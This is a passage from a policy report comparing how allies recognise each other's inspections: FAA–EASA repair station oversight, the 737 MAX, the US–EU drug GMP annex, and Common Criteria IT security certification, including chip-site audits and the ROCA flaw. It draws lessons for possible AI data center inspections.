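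The FAA met the deadline partly by not checking the authorities' readiness thoroughly. Each authority had assessed its own abilities on a form. The auditors reviewed eight of these forms and found that four had blanks and six had unclear answers, for instance about how many inspectors the authority needed. The FAA had approved all eight authorities anyway. Its staff had no instructions on what counted as enough inspectors, so they used their own judgment.

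The inspections also had gaps. The auditors checked 15 repair station manuals for the English-language condition and found that 14 had no adequate procedure for meeting it. Most simply stated that employees must know English. The European authorities had approved these manuals. Only 7 of the 44 American and European inspectors whom the auditors interviewed remembered being trained to fill in the inspection checklists, and four of those seven worked in the same office, which had organized its own training.

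The FAA was also getting less information than before. Its own inspectors had visited every year, but the European authorities reported every two years, mainly on the special conditions and serious safety problems. The FAA could have asked for the full reports but had not pressed for them, because it believed the agreement rested on trust and that asking would suggest a lack of confidence in its partners. This seems backwards, since the reports are one of the few things that could have justified that confidence.

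On one visit to a European station, the auditors watched an FAA inspector find two violations of American rules that fell outside the special conditions. The inspector did not know how to record them because the inspector's checklist had no place for them, although EASA's checklist for American stations did. One FAA office had also not fully dealt with EASA's findings more than a year after an inspection.

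The auditors studied the oversight rather than the quality of the repairs, so their findings do not show that European stations were doing unsafe work. The FAA generally agreed with their 12 recommendations. At least one gap has since closed. In 2015, FAA offices had 90 days to submit a plan to correct their failings, while European authorities had no deadline. The 2024 guidance gives both 90 days.

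The FAA uses risk to decide which repair stations get the most attention, both in the US and abroad. In 2016 a second audit, by the US Congress's audit office (the GAO), found that the FAA had no goals or performance measures for judging whether this approach was effective. The FAA was responsible for nearly 4,800 repair stations at the time.

Meanwhile, the FAA had been withdrawing its inspectors from Europe. It had 23 there in 2005 and 13 in 2013, and in 2015 it was about to close its last European office. After that, its inspectors would have to cross the Atlantic to check anything there.

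### Congress asks for more American inspections

Congress has always had some reservations about this arrangement. A 2012 law, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, requires maintenance agreements to let the FAA inspect repair stations independently when safety concerns warrant it. It also requires the FAA to inspect foreign stations annually, in a manner consistent with international agreements. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to pay particular attention to foreign stations that do heavy maintenance, the major scheduled overhauls of airliners.

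The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 went further, requiring that the annual inspections be unannounced. At foreign stations that do heavy maintenance on US airliners, supervisors and the people who approve work must have a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, or a foreign equivalent that the FAA accepts. Airlines must report where they had heavy maintenance done abroad and what defects resulted. They may not sign new heavy-maintenance contracts in countries that the FAA rates Category 2 in its assessments of foreign safety oversight. Congress also ordered the FAA to finish a rule on drug and alcohol testing and to begin one on security checks of employees.

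Unannounced annual inspections of every repair station are hard to reconcile with an agreement meant to avoid duplicate inspections. The maintenance annex allows independent inspections when "specific safety concerns" warrant them, so an annual schedule alone would not justify one. Congress allowed for such limits by requiring the FAA to respect international agreements and local law. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2024), an industry group, reads the agreements as requiring the FAA to notify the foreign authority before a visit, but not requiring anyone to notify the station. Surprise visits would then be possible if the authority did not tell the station, but this does not settle whether the FAA may visit every station every year.

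Progress has been slow. The FAA missed a November 16, 2025, deadline for the mechanics' certificates, according to the Transport Workers Union's statement *FAA Must Act to Implement Critical Safety Standards for Foreign Aircraft Repair*. In January 2026 more than 100 Republican and Democratic representatives complained in their *Letter to Administrator Bedford on Implementation of Foreign Repair Station Safety Requirements* that the FAA had completed only the drug-testing rule. Foreign stations have until December 20, 2027, to comply with that rule, which the FAA estimates may affect about 977 stations in 65 countries. Few of those countries require such tests themselves. In August 2026 the FAA also issued instructions for the airlines' reports, according to ARSA's *Maintaining Simplicity in Newly Required Part 121 Reports*.

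Both sides have motives besides safety. The representatives also argued that weaker standards abroad encourage airlines to send jobs overseas, and the union's members could lose theirs. The repair stations would like fewer inspections. But the concern about surprise visits is valid whatever the motives, because a station that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

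The Boeing 737 MAX was the hardest test of the agreement. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, automatic flight-control software pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, and EASA had validated it, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 12, 2019, a day before the FAA did. EASA had relied on the FAA's certification of the aircraft, but the agreement's safeguard clause allowed it to act without waiting for the FAA.

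In September 2019 EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament that EASA would not delegate the approval of Boeing's changes to the FAA. EASA would also conduct its own design review, which would cover more than the software that had caused the crashes. Before the aircraft flew again, Ky wanted both accidents to be fully understood and pilots to be properly trained. EASA's pilots tested the modified MAX in September 2020.

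The FAA cleared the 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on January 27, 2021. Both required new software, wiring changes and more pilot training. EASA also allowed pilots to disconnect a stall warning set off by false readings, since the constant shaking of the controls could distract them, and temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing agreed to work on making the sensor data more reliable in the longer term.

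Ky announced that EASA would be more involved in American projects from then on and would review them more independently. Sassofia describes the current relationship as "Trust but Verify". The two sides nevertheless kept the agreement and its streamlined route for basic projects. Their lists of safety emphasis items now cover subjects that were central to the MAX crashes. EASA has added an item on system safety requirements, and the FAA's 2022 revision includes one on human factors. Neither agency attributes these items to the crashes in its list.

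EASA could do all this because it still employed engineers and test pilots who could examine an airliner. A relying state that had dismissed its own experts to save money would have had the same legal right to reject the FAA's conclusion, but little basis for deciding whether to do so.

### Gulfstream and Bombardier

In the MAX case the regulators disagreed about safety, but in a January 2026 dispute between the United States and Canada, which have their own aviation agreement, the pressure came from a politician. President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified four models from Gulfstream, an American rival. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. A White House official then said Trump did not mean to decertify Canadian aircraft already in operation.

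Regulators normally withdraw a certificate because they have found something wrong with the aircraft. Trump had not pointed to any defect in the Bombardier jets and was using their certification as leverage in a dispute about other aircraft. The US–EU agreement would offer some protection against this tactic. A government could not easily present it as a response to a safety risk. If the government suspended recognition instead, it would have to give 30 days' notice with reasons, and earlier approvals would remain valid. But it could still leave the agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

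The demand that Canada approve the Gulfstream jets is harder to guard against. If a regulator gives in to a threat like this, other countries that rely on its certificates may have no way to tell the resulting certificate from one issued after a proper review.

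## The US–EU agreement on drug factory inspections

American and European drug regulators have tried twice to recognize each other's factory inspections. The first attempt began in 1998 and required each side to find the other's inspection system equivalent to its own. It never came into full use. The second has worked since November 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now often reads a European inspection report instead of sending its own staff. Because the partners were the same both times, comparing the attempts can help explain what allies need before they can rely on each other's inspectors.

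### What a drug factory inspector checks

Drug factories have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of systems for ensuring that a medicine has the right identity, strength, quality and purity. The current agreement, in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), defines GMP to include good raw materials, sound operating procedures, reliable laboratories and a routine for investigating anything that goes wrong. Regulators inspect these systems because tests on finished medicines can miss problems. A laboratory usually destroys the tablets it tests, so it can test only a sample of a batch, and any contamination may be in the rest.

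On a routine visit, FDA inspectors examine materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labeling, and laboratory controls, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops. Some patients lost their vision, and some died. Inspectors who visited the factory found that staff had not followed procedures for keeping microbes out.

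The US–EU agreement mostly concerns "surveillance" inspections, the FDA's term for its routine visits to factories whose drugs are already on sale. The FDA also makes preapproval inspections before it lets a company sell a new drug, and for-cause inspections after a complaint or another sign of trouble.

### Why the 1998 annex failed

The 1998 agreement had an annex on good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections, which took effect that December. The regulators then had three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. To count as equivalent, the systems only had to be "sufficiently comparable" for an inspection to show whether a factory met the requirements. After the three years, each regulator would normally endorse the other's reports.

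However, the two sides had not fully agreed on how to define good manufacturing practice. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) points out that the annex contained two definitions and a promise to revisit them.

The FDA was also unprepared. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) found that nearly three months into the transition, the agency had no comprehensive plan for assessing the European countries. Another GAO report with the same title found that the FDA had not decided how to apply the annex's criteria for equivalence. The FDA estimated that it would need about $10 million for the transition and the first year of operation, including the cost of about 125 full-time employees.

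The consumer group Public Citizen (2000) called the criteria "strikingly vague". One criterion was that an inspectorate have the authority to make inspections. Public Citizen said that most European regulators surely had this authority, and that the FDA should ask how many inspections they made, how long these took and how many inspectors went. This was a fair criticism, because a regulator can have a power it seldom uses. The group also objected that a joint committee would decide on equivalence in closed meetings.

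ECA Academy's *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement* attributes the failure to the very different US and EU legal systems, and also mentions the question of how to share detailed inspection results.

The transition period ended on November 30, 2001, before the assessments were finished, and nobody formally extended it. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) reports that the FDA had received several requests for a program to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003, and still seemed to be considering it. By then the two sides were using little of the annex except a system for alerting each other to problems. This is the European side's account, but the EU's other agreements lend it some support. Preparations with Canada and Japan also overran, but the regulators extended them and completed them, with Canada in early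 2003 and with Japan in May 2004.

### What changed before 2017

The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 allowed the FDA to recognize inspections by any foreign regulator it found capable of conducting inspections that met American requirements. The FDA no longer had to find the regulator's whole system equivalent to its own.

The EU still uses equivalence to assess the FDA, with almost the same definition as in 1998. It completed its assessment in June 2017, within four months of signing the amended annex. The standard itself was therefore not impossible to meet, and the other changes probably mattered at least as much.

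An inspection report may contain trade secrets, such as how a company makes its product, so the FDA used to black out large parts of its reports before sharing them. As a result, foreign regulators could not rely on the reports, according to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), an expert committee study that the FDA requested. A 2012 law lets the FDA share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's written consent. The FDA must first certify that the government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them, and obtain its written commitment to do so.

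The regulators also did much of the groundwork before they signed, whereas in 1998 the two sides had signed first and left the FDA to work out its method afterward. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe audits of its national inspectorates. The FDA had observed 14 audits by March 2017, according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections*.

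Finally, the amended annex had deadlines with consequences. Recognition would begin on November 1, 2017, only if the FDA had assessed at least eight national authorities. If the FDA had not assessed every national authority by July 15, 2019, the whole annex would terminate, although late paperwork from the authorities would extend the deadline. The annex also gave American exporters a reason to want the FDA to finish. European importers normally have to retest medicines from abroad, but American-made medicines would become exempt once the FDA had recognized every EU authority for human medicines.

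The exemption is a reminder that the agreement came out of trade negotiations. The National Academies committee worried that commercial goals could take priority over public health, and recommended that medicines regulators lead the design of future agreements. Three of its members wanted to exclude trade negotiators from the process entirely.

### How the FDA assesses an inspectorate

EU law sets the main requirements for drug inspections, but each country has some discretion in how it applies them. The FDA therefore assessed each country separately. The FAA, its aviation counterpart, leaves most such assessments to EASA.

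An assessment starts with an audit that the Europeans would conduct anyway. Under the EU's Joint Audit Programme, inspectors from other European countries audit a national inspectorate. Norway and the United Kingdom audited Sweden's, for example. The FDA gets three months' notice so it can observe. The auditors study the inspectorate's procedures and staff, then go with its inspectors to a drug factory and watch them work. An American observer can judge both how well the local inspectors do their job and how strict the auditors are.

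The auditors use a list of 78 indicators, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). Most of the indicators come from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an arrangement among more than 50 regulators, including the FDA. PIC/S develops common standards for good manufacturing practice and tries to harmonize inspection procedures. It also audits its members' inspectorates, and the EU could take the PIC/S audits of the FDA into account. The US and the EU therefore shared an idea of what makes an inspectorate competent before they started assessing each other. Governments that wanted to recognize each other's data center inspections would need a similar checklist and some practice using it.

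Members of PIC/S do not have to accept each other's inspections, and shared membership does not guarantee that a report will be useful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA began to consult reports from more PIC/S regulators, but it combined them with other information and did not use them to replace its own inspections. According to the GAO, the FDA once received a foreign report that was only three pages long and lacked the detail to be usable.

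After the audit, the national authority sends the FDA the audit report and a record of how it corrected any failings. It also sends four of its own inspection reports, its procedures for writing them, and the training files of the inspectors involved, so an FDA reviewer who finds a weak report can check how its writer was trained. The authority also lists the factories it oversees, which helps the FDA judge whether the authority has enough inspectors.

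A senior official must sign a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, such as inspectors owning shares in companies they inspect. The FDA also reviews the country's GMP legislation to see whether inspectors have the powers they need.

The FDA gets the documents translated into English and then has 70 days to decide. It promised two assessment teams, so it could assess two authorities at a time. If each of the 28 assessments had taken the full 70 days, the two teams would have needed 980 days, or more than two and a half years.

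The decision depends on seven criteria. The authority must have the legal power to inspect, manage conflicts of interest, evaluate and reduce risks, oversee its factories properly, have and use sufficient resources, employ qualified inspectors, and be able to protect the public from bad medicines. These criteria are still broad, and they don't include a minimum number of inspections, which Public Citizen wanted. But the FDA now has 78 indicators and inspection reports to help it apply them. If the FDA rejects an authority, it must explain what the authority needs to correct, and the EU can ask for a reassessment.

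By November 1, 2017, the FDA had recognized Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, the eight countries it needed. It recognized the other 20 over the next 20 months. Germany was second to last, on June 26, 2019, and Slovakia was last, on July 11, four days before the annex's original termination date. Countries that were ready early could start fairly quickly because they did not have to wait for the slower ones.

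To keep its status, each authority must undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe. This is lighter supervision than the yearly schedule of sampling visits in aviation. But the FDA can drop an authority much faster than the FAA can, because it only has to give objective reasons in writing and the annex sets no waiting period. After dropping an authority, the FDA continues to accept that authority's earlier reports unless it has health or safety concerns about them.

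### How the regulators use each other's reports

Suppose the FDA wants to check a tablet factory in Cork. It asks Ireland's Health Products Regulatory Authority for its latest inspection report on the factory, and the Irish agency has 30 days to send it. If the report suggests that the factory needs another inspection, the FDA asks the agency to conduct one, explaining what to examine and by when. The agency has 15 days to say whether it can. If it declines, the FDA can inspect the factory itself, and Irish inspectors may join.

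A regulator that accepts another's inspection report relies only on the facts in it. If Irish inspectors report a dirty filling machine, the FDA can accept that finding and still disagree with the Irish regulator about what to do. Their enforcement options also differ, since European regulators can issue a statement of non-compliance, after which the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, while an FDA warning letter only notifies a company of its violations. The agreement is therefore closer to reliance than to full mutual recognition, despite its name.

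The National Academies committee compared 11 recognition agreements for medicines and found that regulators routinely exchange inspection reports only under the US–EU agreement. Under the others, they mainly exchange certificates and provide reports on request. A certificate is quicker to read, but it contains only the inspectors' verdict. A report lets the relying regulator see what the inspectors looked at and whether their conclusions make sense. However, it also contains more trade secrets.

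The FDA can reject a report if, for example, it is inconsistent or if defects have turned up in the medicine. Either side can also inspect a factory in the other's territory after giving written notice. These visits should be exceptional, but unlike the aviation maintenance annex, this annex does not require a specific safety concern to justify them.

FDA officials gave the GAO several reasons for continuing to inspect in Europe. The European report may cover a different part of the factory's work. The FDA may have a tip from a confidential informant or expect a lawsuit. European inspectors may also be too busy to conduct an inspection the FDA has requested. And European drug inspectors don't cover sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, which the FDA treats as drugs, because European regulators treat them as cosmetics.

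### What the agreement covers

The annex started with ordinary human medicines and left harder products for later. It excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, along with veterinary vaccines and similar products. A joint committee was supposed to consider by July 2022 whether to add human vaccines and medicines made from plasma, but both were still outside the agreement in June 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). In the meantime, a regulator planning a routine inspection of a factory that makes these vaccines or medicines has to notify its counterpart and let it join, which gives both sides some experience for a future decision.

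The agreement began to cover animal medicines on May 30, 2023, when the FDA recognized 16 countries' authorities. The FDA completed the remaining assessments on May 29, 2026, and European importers have not had to retest American animal medicines since then. This second round of assessments took three years from the first recognitions to the last, even though the method was already established.

The annex only partly covers preapproval inspections. It allows one regulator to ask another to carry them out, but the FDA wants to understand its partners' programs thoroughly before relying on them for this. Each preapproval inspection depends on the details of a particular drug application, which the FDA must decide on by a legal deadline. The FDA does use European surveillance reports to help decide whether a preapproval inspection is necessary.

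The United States has similar agreements with two countries outside the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The United Kingdom needed its own agreement when it left the EU, and that agreement took effect on January 1, 2021. The Swiss agreement entered into force in July 2023, after each country's regulator had assessed the other.

### Inspections saved

In the agreement's first two years, the FDA postponed 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. Abdoo, an FDA associate commissioner, gave this figure in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019). European inspectors had also conducted 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had conducted 14 for them.

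The GAO found that European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. The FDA made 621 foreign drug inspections itself in 2023. Without the European reports, it would have needed about a third more to cover the same factories. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, its inspections in Germany fell 71%, from 69 to 20, while its foreign inspections overall fell 36%.

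The latest figures are hard to reconcile. GMP Publishing's summary *FDA: 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives a record 198 inspections under recognition agreements in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts only 61, while its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 393, of which 368 were in the EU and 25 in the United Kingdom. The higher figure also includes animal drugs and some biological products, but these seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 300. The agreement clearly saves inspections, but it is hard to tell how many it saves now.

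There is much less evidence on whether medicines stayed as safe. The National Academies committee found too little data to judge the health effects of recognition agreements, though some were already 20 years old. Most of the agreements did not call for anyone to measure those effects. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more data. The GAO's 2024 report counted the inspections that European reports had replaced, but it did not test whether European and American inspectors would have found the same problems.

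The FDA's inspection results for 2025 are only weakly reassuring. About 11% of the 103 inspections in Europe found problems serious enough for regulatory action, compared with 18% worldwide. The sample is small, and it includes inspections by the European regulators themselves, so a lenient regulator would make the results look better.

### Whether recognition helps where the risk is highest

One objection to recognition is that it saves visits to the factories that need them least. The FDA recognizes only capable inspectorates, so the factories it stops visiting already have competent inspectors. European sites had the best scores in FDA inspections in fiscal 2024, according to PwC's *FDA’s drug quality assurance* (2025). About half of the FDA's 75 warning letters in 2018 and 2019 went to drug manufacturers in China and India, according to figures cited by the National Academies committee.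 The United States has no recognition agreement with either country.

Where the risk lies is less clear than this suggests. In fiscal 2025 only 8% of inspections in China led to the most serious classification, compared with nearly 22% in the United States. But the FDA chooses many of the factories it inspects because it considers them risky, so these figures do not show how good a country's factories are on average. The FDA has also traditionally announced its foreign inspections in advance, which may make foreign factories look better than they are. By May 2024, it had started 94 unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China under a pilot program to compare announced and unannounced visits.

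Defenders of recognition reply that it frees inspectors from trips to countries like Germany so that they can visit countries like India. FDA officials told the GAO that a larger share of foreign trips now goes to India and China. But in the GAO's own figures, the two countries' share of the FDA's foreign drug inspections barely changed, from 48% in fiscal 2019 to 49% in fiscal 2023, while the number of inspections there fell from 472 to 302. The agreement was already partly in operation in 2019, so these figures don't cleanly compare the periods before and after it. The FDA was also short of inspectors, and without the European reports it might have cut its visits to Asia even further. Coverage has since improved. In fiscal 2024 the FDA inspected 34% of the Indian sites in its catalog and 28% of the Chinese ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

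Recognition may have contributed to the shortage of inspectors. With fewer trips to Europe, inspectors spend more of their time on long journeys to Asia, and officials consider travel the biggest reason inspectors quit. They described one inspector who left home on a Thursday and traveled for 41 hours to reach China for a Monday inspection. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people for its main pool of about 230 drug inspectors and lost 105. More than a third of the pool lacked the experience to inspect abroad alone, so the agency could not send every inspector freed from European work to India.

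Sharing inspections in third countries would answer the objection more directly. The annex allows but does not require each side to accept the other's reports on factories outside both territories. If a French inspector has just visited a factory in Hyderabad, the FDA could read the French report and visit another factory nearby. The National Academies committee urged both sides to start sharing these inspections immediately because it saw no reason why inspectors who were competent at home would be less competent abroad.

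The FDA began substituting European regulators' inspection reports for its own inspections in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of its travel. It used about 30 reports this way in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five in fiscal 2023, because European regulators were also traveling less. Since October 1, 2025, after a pilot program, EU regulators have been able to postpone an inspection if the FDA has already visited the factory, but they decide case by case.

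The option does not help much if neither side makes enough trips. In fiscal 2025 the FDA recognized no foreign regulator's inspections in China or India.

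## The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security certificates

The aviation and drug agreements let governments accept each other's inspections of workplaces, while the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) mostly covers examinations of products, such as firewalls, operating systems and passport chips. It had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to CCRA's *News and Events*. Its certificates deal with protection against deliberate attack, which is what a government would most want to know about a data center. Members accept each other's basic security evaluations fairly freely, but outside Europe they hardly accept the most thorough ones. European certifiers also share audits of chip factories, which are the closest existing match to a data center inspection.

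### How an evaluation works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A Canadian company that wants to sell a firewall to Japanese government offices would start by writing a security target. This document limits the evaluation to what it lists, which includes the threats the firewall should resist, its security functions, and the parts of the product to be examined.

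The company can base its security target on a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one type of product. Officials can easily compare two firewalls if laboratories evaluated both against the same profile. Without a profile, a company might get its certificate by claiming much less than its competitor.

The company then hires a laboratory licensed to do these evaluations. The evaluators set up the firewall using the company's manual, run tests, search for known vulnerabilities and try to exploit any that might apply. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) draws on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory to describe what can go wrong. A security target may list twelve encryption options when the device has only nine. Some manuals are so poor that the evaluator gets lost and has to reset the device to its factory settings.

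The laboratory reports to a national certification body, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The whole process takes months or years and often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Many certificates state an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the security functions work as described. At EAL4, it also studies the detailed design and some of the source code. At EAL7, the developer has to support the design with formal mathematical proofs. The levels measure how thorough the evaluation was, so a product with modest security claims can have a high level. The United States has stopped using the levels in its program and requires products to match a protection profile exactly.

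### Countries that issue certificates and countries that accept them

Some CCRA members have certification bodies whose certificates the other members accept. The rest, called certificate-consuming participants, only accept certificates. There were 18 issuing programs in March 2023. Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus, the only countries that joined in 2025, all joined as consumers, so they can use other members' certificates without paying for an inspectorate. The same division could suit AI data-center inspections, since few allies host many data centers and inspectors are scarce.

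Members can also stop issuing certificates. The United Kingdom did so in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre decided that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and that British companies had little demand for it. New Zealand followed in 2021. Both still accept other members' certificates. The United Kingdom also said it would keep helping to write protection profiles, which should preserve some of the expertise it needs to judge those certificates.

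A country that wants to issue certificates must first show that its certification body is competent. Experts from other issuing countries shadow the body while it oversees evaluations. After that, its peers assess its procedures, records and supervision of laboratories about every five years. The drug agreement uses a similar method.

Companies can choose which country certifies their products, unlike aircraft designers, who must apply to their home regulator. CCRA's *Certified Products* (2024) shows that Microsoft, an American company, got certificates for its database software from Germany and Spain. Fox-IT, a Dutch company, had a network security device certified in Singapore in 2020 and a version of it certified in the Netherlands in 2023. Companies may go abroad for innocent reasons, such as a shorter wait. But they also choose and pay their laboratories, and Patel cites economists who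 argue that this gives laboratories an incentive to be lenient. Recognition strengthens the incentive, because the certificate counts in every member country.

### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Under the original arrangement of 2000, members recognized certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012 their management committee agreed to change this limit, in a vision statement published by the CCRA (2012). An undated NATO page still lists EAL4 as the limit.

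The committee wanted governments, companies and laboratories to write "collaborative protection profiles" together. Several governments could then use the same profile when buying equipment, and the evaluations would be more repeatable and easier to compare. Recognition of certificates without such a profile would stop at EAL2. All the members liked the idea of joint profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. The revised arrangement took effect anyway, on September 8, 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. (BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.)

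Members now recognize certificates up to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative profile, and up to EAL2 if it doesn't. A product without such a profile can earn a higher level, but other members treat its certificate as EAL2. Fox-IT's data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, earned an EAL7 certificate in the Netherlands in 2023, but the CCRA only requires Japan to treat it as EAL2.

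The most thorough evaluations lose the most recognition because their results are harder to compare. Two laboratories can both complete an EAL4 evaluation of a firewall and test quite different things. A collaborative profile, by contrast, specifies tests for each requirement, so a Japanese official can find out what a Canadian laboratory did. Finding unknown flaws is much harder to standardize. As Patel explains, nobody can write instructions for it, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

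The members therefore made evaluations more consistent but less thorough. Evaluations based on protection profiles usually assume an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. A foreign intelligence service has far greater resources. If allies agreed on a checklist for data centers, they could probably recognize each other's findings on fences, visitor logs and staff vetting easily. They would find it harder to recognize a finding that a site could withstand attacks by the most capable states, as RAND's Security Level 5 requires.

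Members can also refuse certificates on national security grounds. An earlier version of the CCRA let a member refuse to recognize a certificate for a particular use if doing so would conflict with its laws or official obligations. The exception is more explicit in the European SOG-IS agreement (1999), under which a government considering a product to protect classified information does not have to recognize its certificate for that purpose. Under rules like these, Japan could accept the Canadian firewall for its tax offices and still test it separately for its defense ministry.

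If governments regarded the most valuable model weights as a matter of national security, an agreement on AI data centers with the same exception might cover only the facilities they worried about least.

### Deeper recognition in Europe

SOG-IS is a smaller group of European governments that went further than the CCRA. Since 2010 its members have recognized certificates up to EAL4 for products in general. They recognize levels up to EAL7 for smartcards and similar devices, and for hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. These higher-level certificates must come from a certification body that the group has approved for that kind of product.

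Smartcards were a natural place to start because European chipmakers, laboratories and certifiers had worked together for years on ways to attack them. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smartcards account for 32% of all Common Criteria certificates and that 97% of certified smartcards are at EAL4 or above.

Even so, certifiers in this group were not equally strict. Certified products often contain other certified products, and German and Dutch rules require a fresh evaluation of the oldest one every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues checked how old the component certificates were when new smartcards were certified. About 1% of Dutch cases, 19% of French cases and 23% of German cases exceeded the 18-month limit. The true figures may be lower, since certifiers do not publish every reassessment. The French figure has fallen to 4% since 2020. But certificates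 from all three countries had the same standing, so a buyer had no particular reason to notice the difference.

The European Union has since turned Common Criteria recognition into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which correspond roughly to EAL1–3 and EAL4–7, according to QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*.

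The EUCC has no general ceiling like the CCRA's, but it imposes more conditions on its higher level. Only a national authority, or a body acting with its approval, can issue "high" certificates, and experts from other countries assess the bodies that issue them. The toughest vulnerability tests are normally available only for product types with agreed methods or a suitable protection profile. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security.

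In all these arrangements, the higher a certificate's level of assurance, the fewer countries have to accept it. Thirty-six countries accept a basic evaluation, but only a group of European countries accepts the most thorough evaluations, and mainly for products they know well. The EU could go further than the CCRA because its members share legislation, regulators and a court. A group such as the United States, Japan and Britain shares none of these, so its members would probably have to start with a low level of assurance or a narrow subject.

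### Audits of chip factories

Someone who steals a chip's design or secret keys from the factory may be able to break into the finished product. At EAL3 and above, evaluators therefore also check the security of the places where companies develop and make the product. For chips and smartcards, this usually involves visiting the site. These audits are the part of the Common Criteria most like a data center inspection, but they begin above the CCRA's general limit of EAL2 for mutual recognition. Most experience with sharing them comes from Europe.

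The auditors work from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), one of a series of technical documents that SOG-IS members maintain. It credits the certification bodies of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The requirements cover matters such as access to the building, staff, computer networks and the handling of sensitive material. The EU approved its own version, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), for use in the EUCC. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

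The requirements ran to about 60 pages when van Swieten described using them in *Experience with the JIL document*. Their examples helped evaluators understand how far each requirement went and companies understand what auditors expected. A company could protect its site in a different way if it showed that the protection was at least as good. Equivalence was thus decided for one site at a time, not for a whole country's rules.

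A site can also have its own security target. Smartflex's *Site Security Target* (2019), which the French cybersecurity agency published, describes a factory in Singapore that assembles modules for smartcards. The factory occupies two floors of a five-storey building, so its security depends partly on who can reach the other three. Sii's *Site Security Target Lite* (2023) describes an office where staff write and test software for the chipmaker NXP. This security target covers only development, because the chips are made and delivered elsewhere.

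American agents needed the help of Singapore's police to get into Megaspeed's premises, but a factory that wants a certificate, like the one in Singapore, has its own reasons to let auditors in. Data center operators might also let auditors in if they needed a certificate to attract customers or buy chips. An operator with something to hide could do without a certificate unless the law required one.

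One site audit can serve several certifiers. If a German chip and a French smartcard pass through the same factory, both countries' certifiers need evidence that the factory is secure. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Site Technical Audit Report (STAR) Template* gives evaluators a standard format for recording their findings. The German certifier's report can then support the French certificate without a second visit, as long as it covers the relevant work and is recent enough.

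Like the US–EU drug agreement, this system shares the details of an inspection as well as the verdict. Under the template, only the company, the laboratories and the certification bodies may see the report, on a "need to know" basis. Data center operators might accept similar limits, although these would not rule out spying by a host government.

A factory audit can establish that outsiders are unlikely to steal a chip design from the site, but the same kind of audit at a data center would not show who is renting computing power or what they are doing with it. The requirements would therefore be a useful starting point for a security inspection but of little use for a workload inspection.

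### ROCA

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library used on chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Each RSA key pair has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which depends on two secret prime numbers. Infineon's library picked primes that followed a pattern, and an attacker who knew the pattern could calculate some private keys from the public keys alone.

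The flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian identity cards and at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) puts the number of Estonian cards at 760,000. Estonians use these cards to sign documents and vote online, and an attacker could in theory have impersonated their owners.

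The chips had certificates at high assurance levels. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, linked the flaw directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those. The number is so large because evaluators do not re-examine a certified chip when a company builds a smartcard on it. The company has to show that it uses the chip correctly. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake about the chip carries over to every card that uses it.

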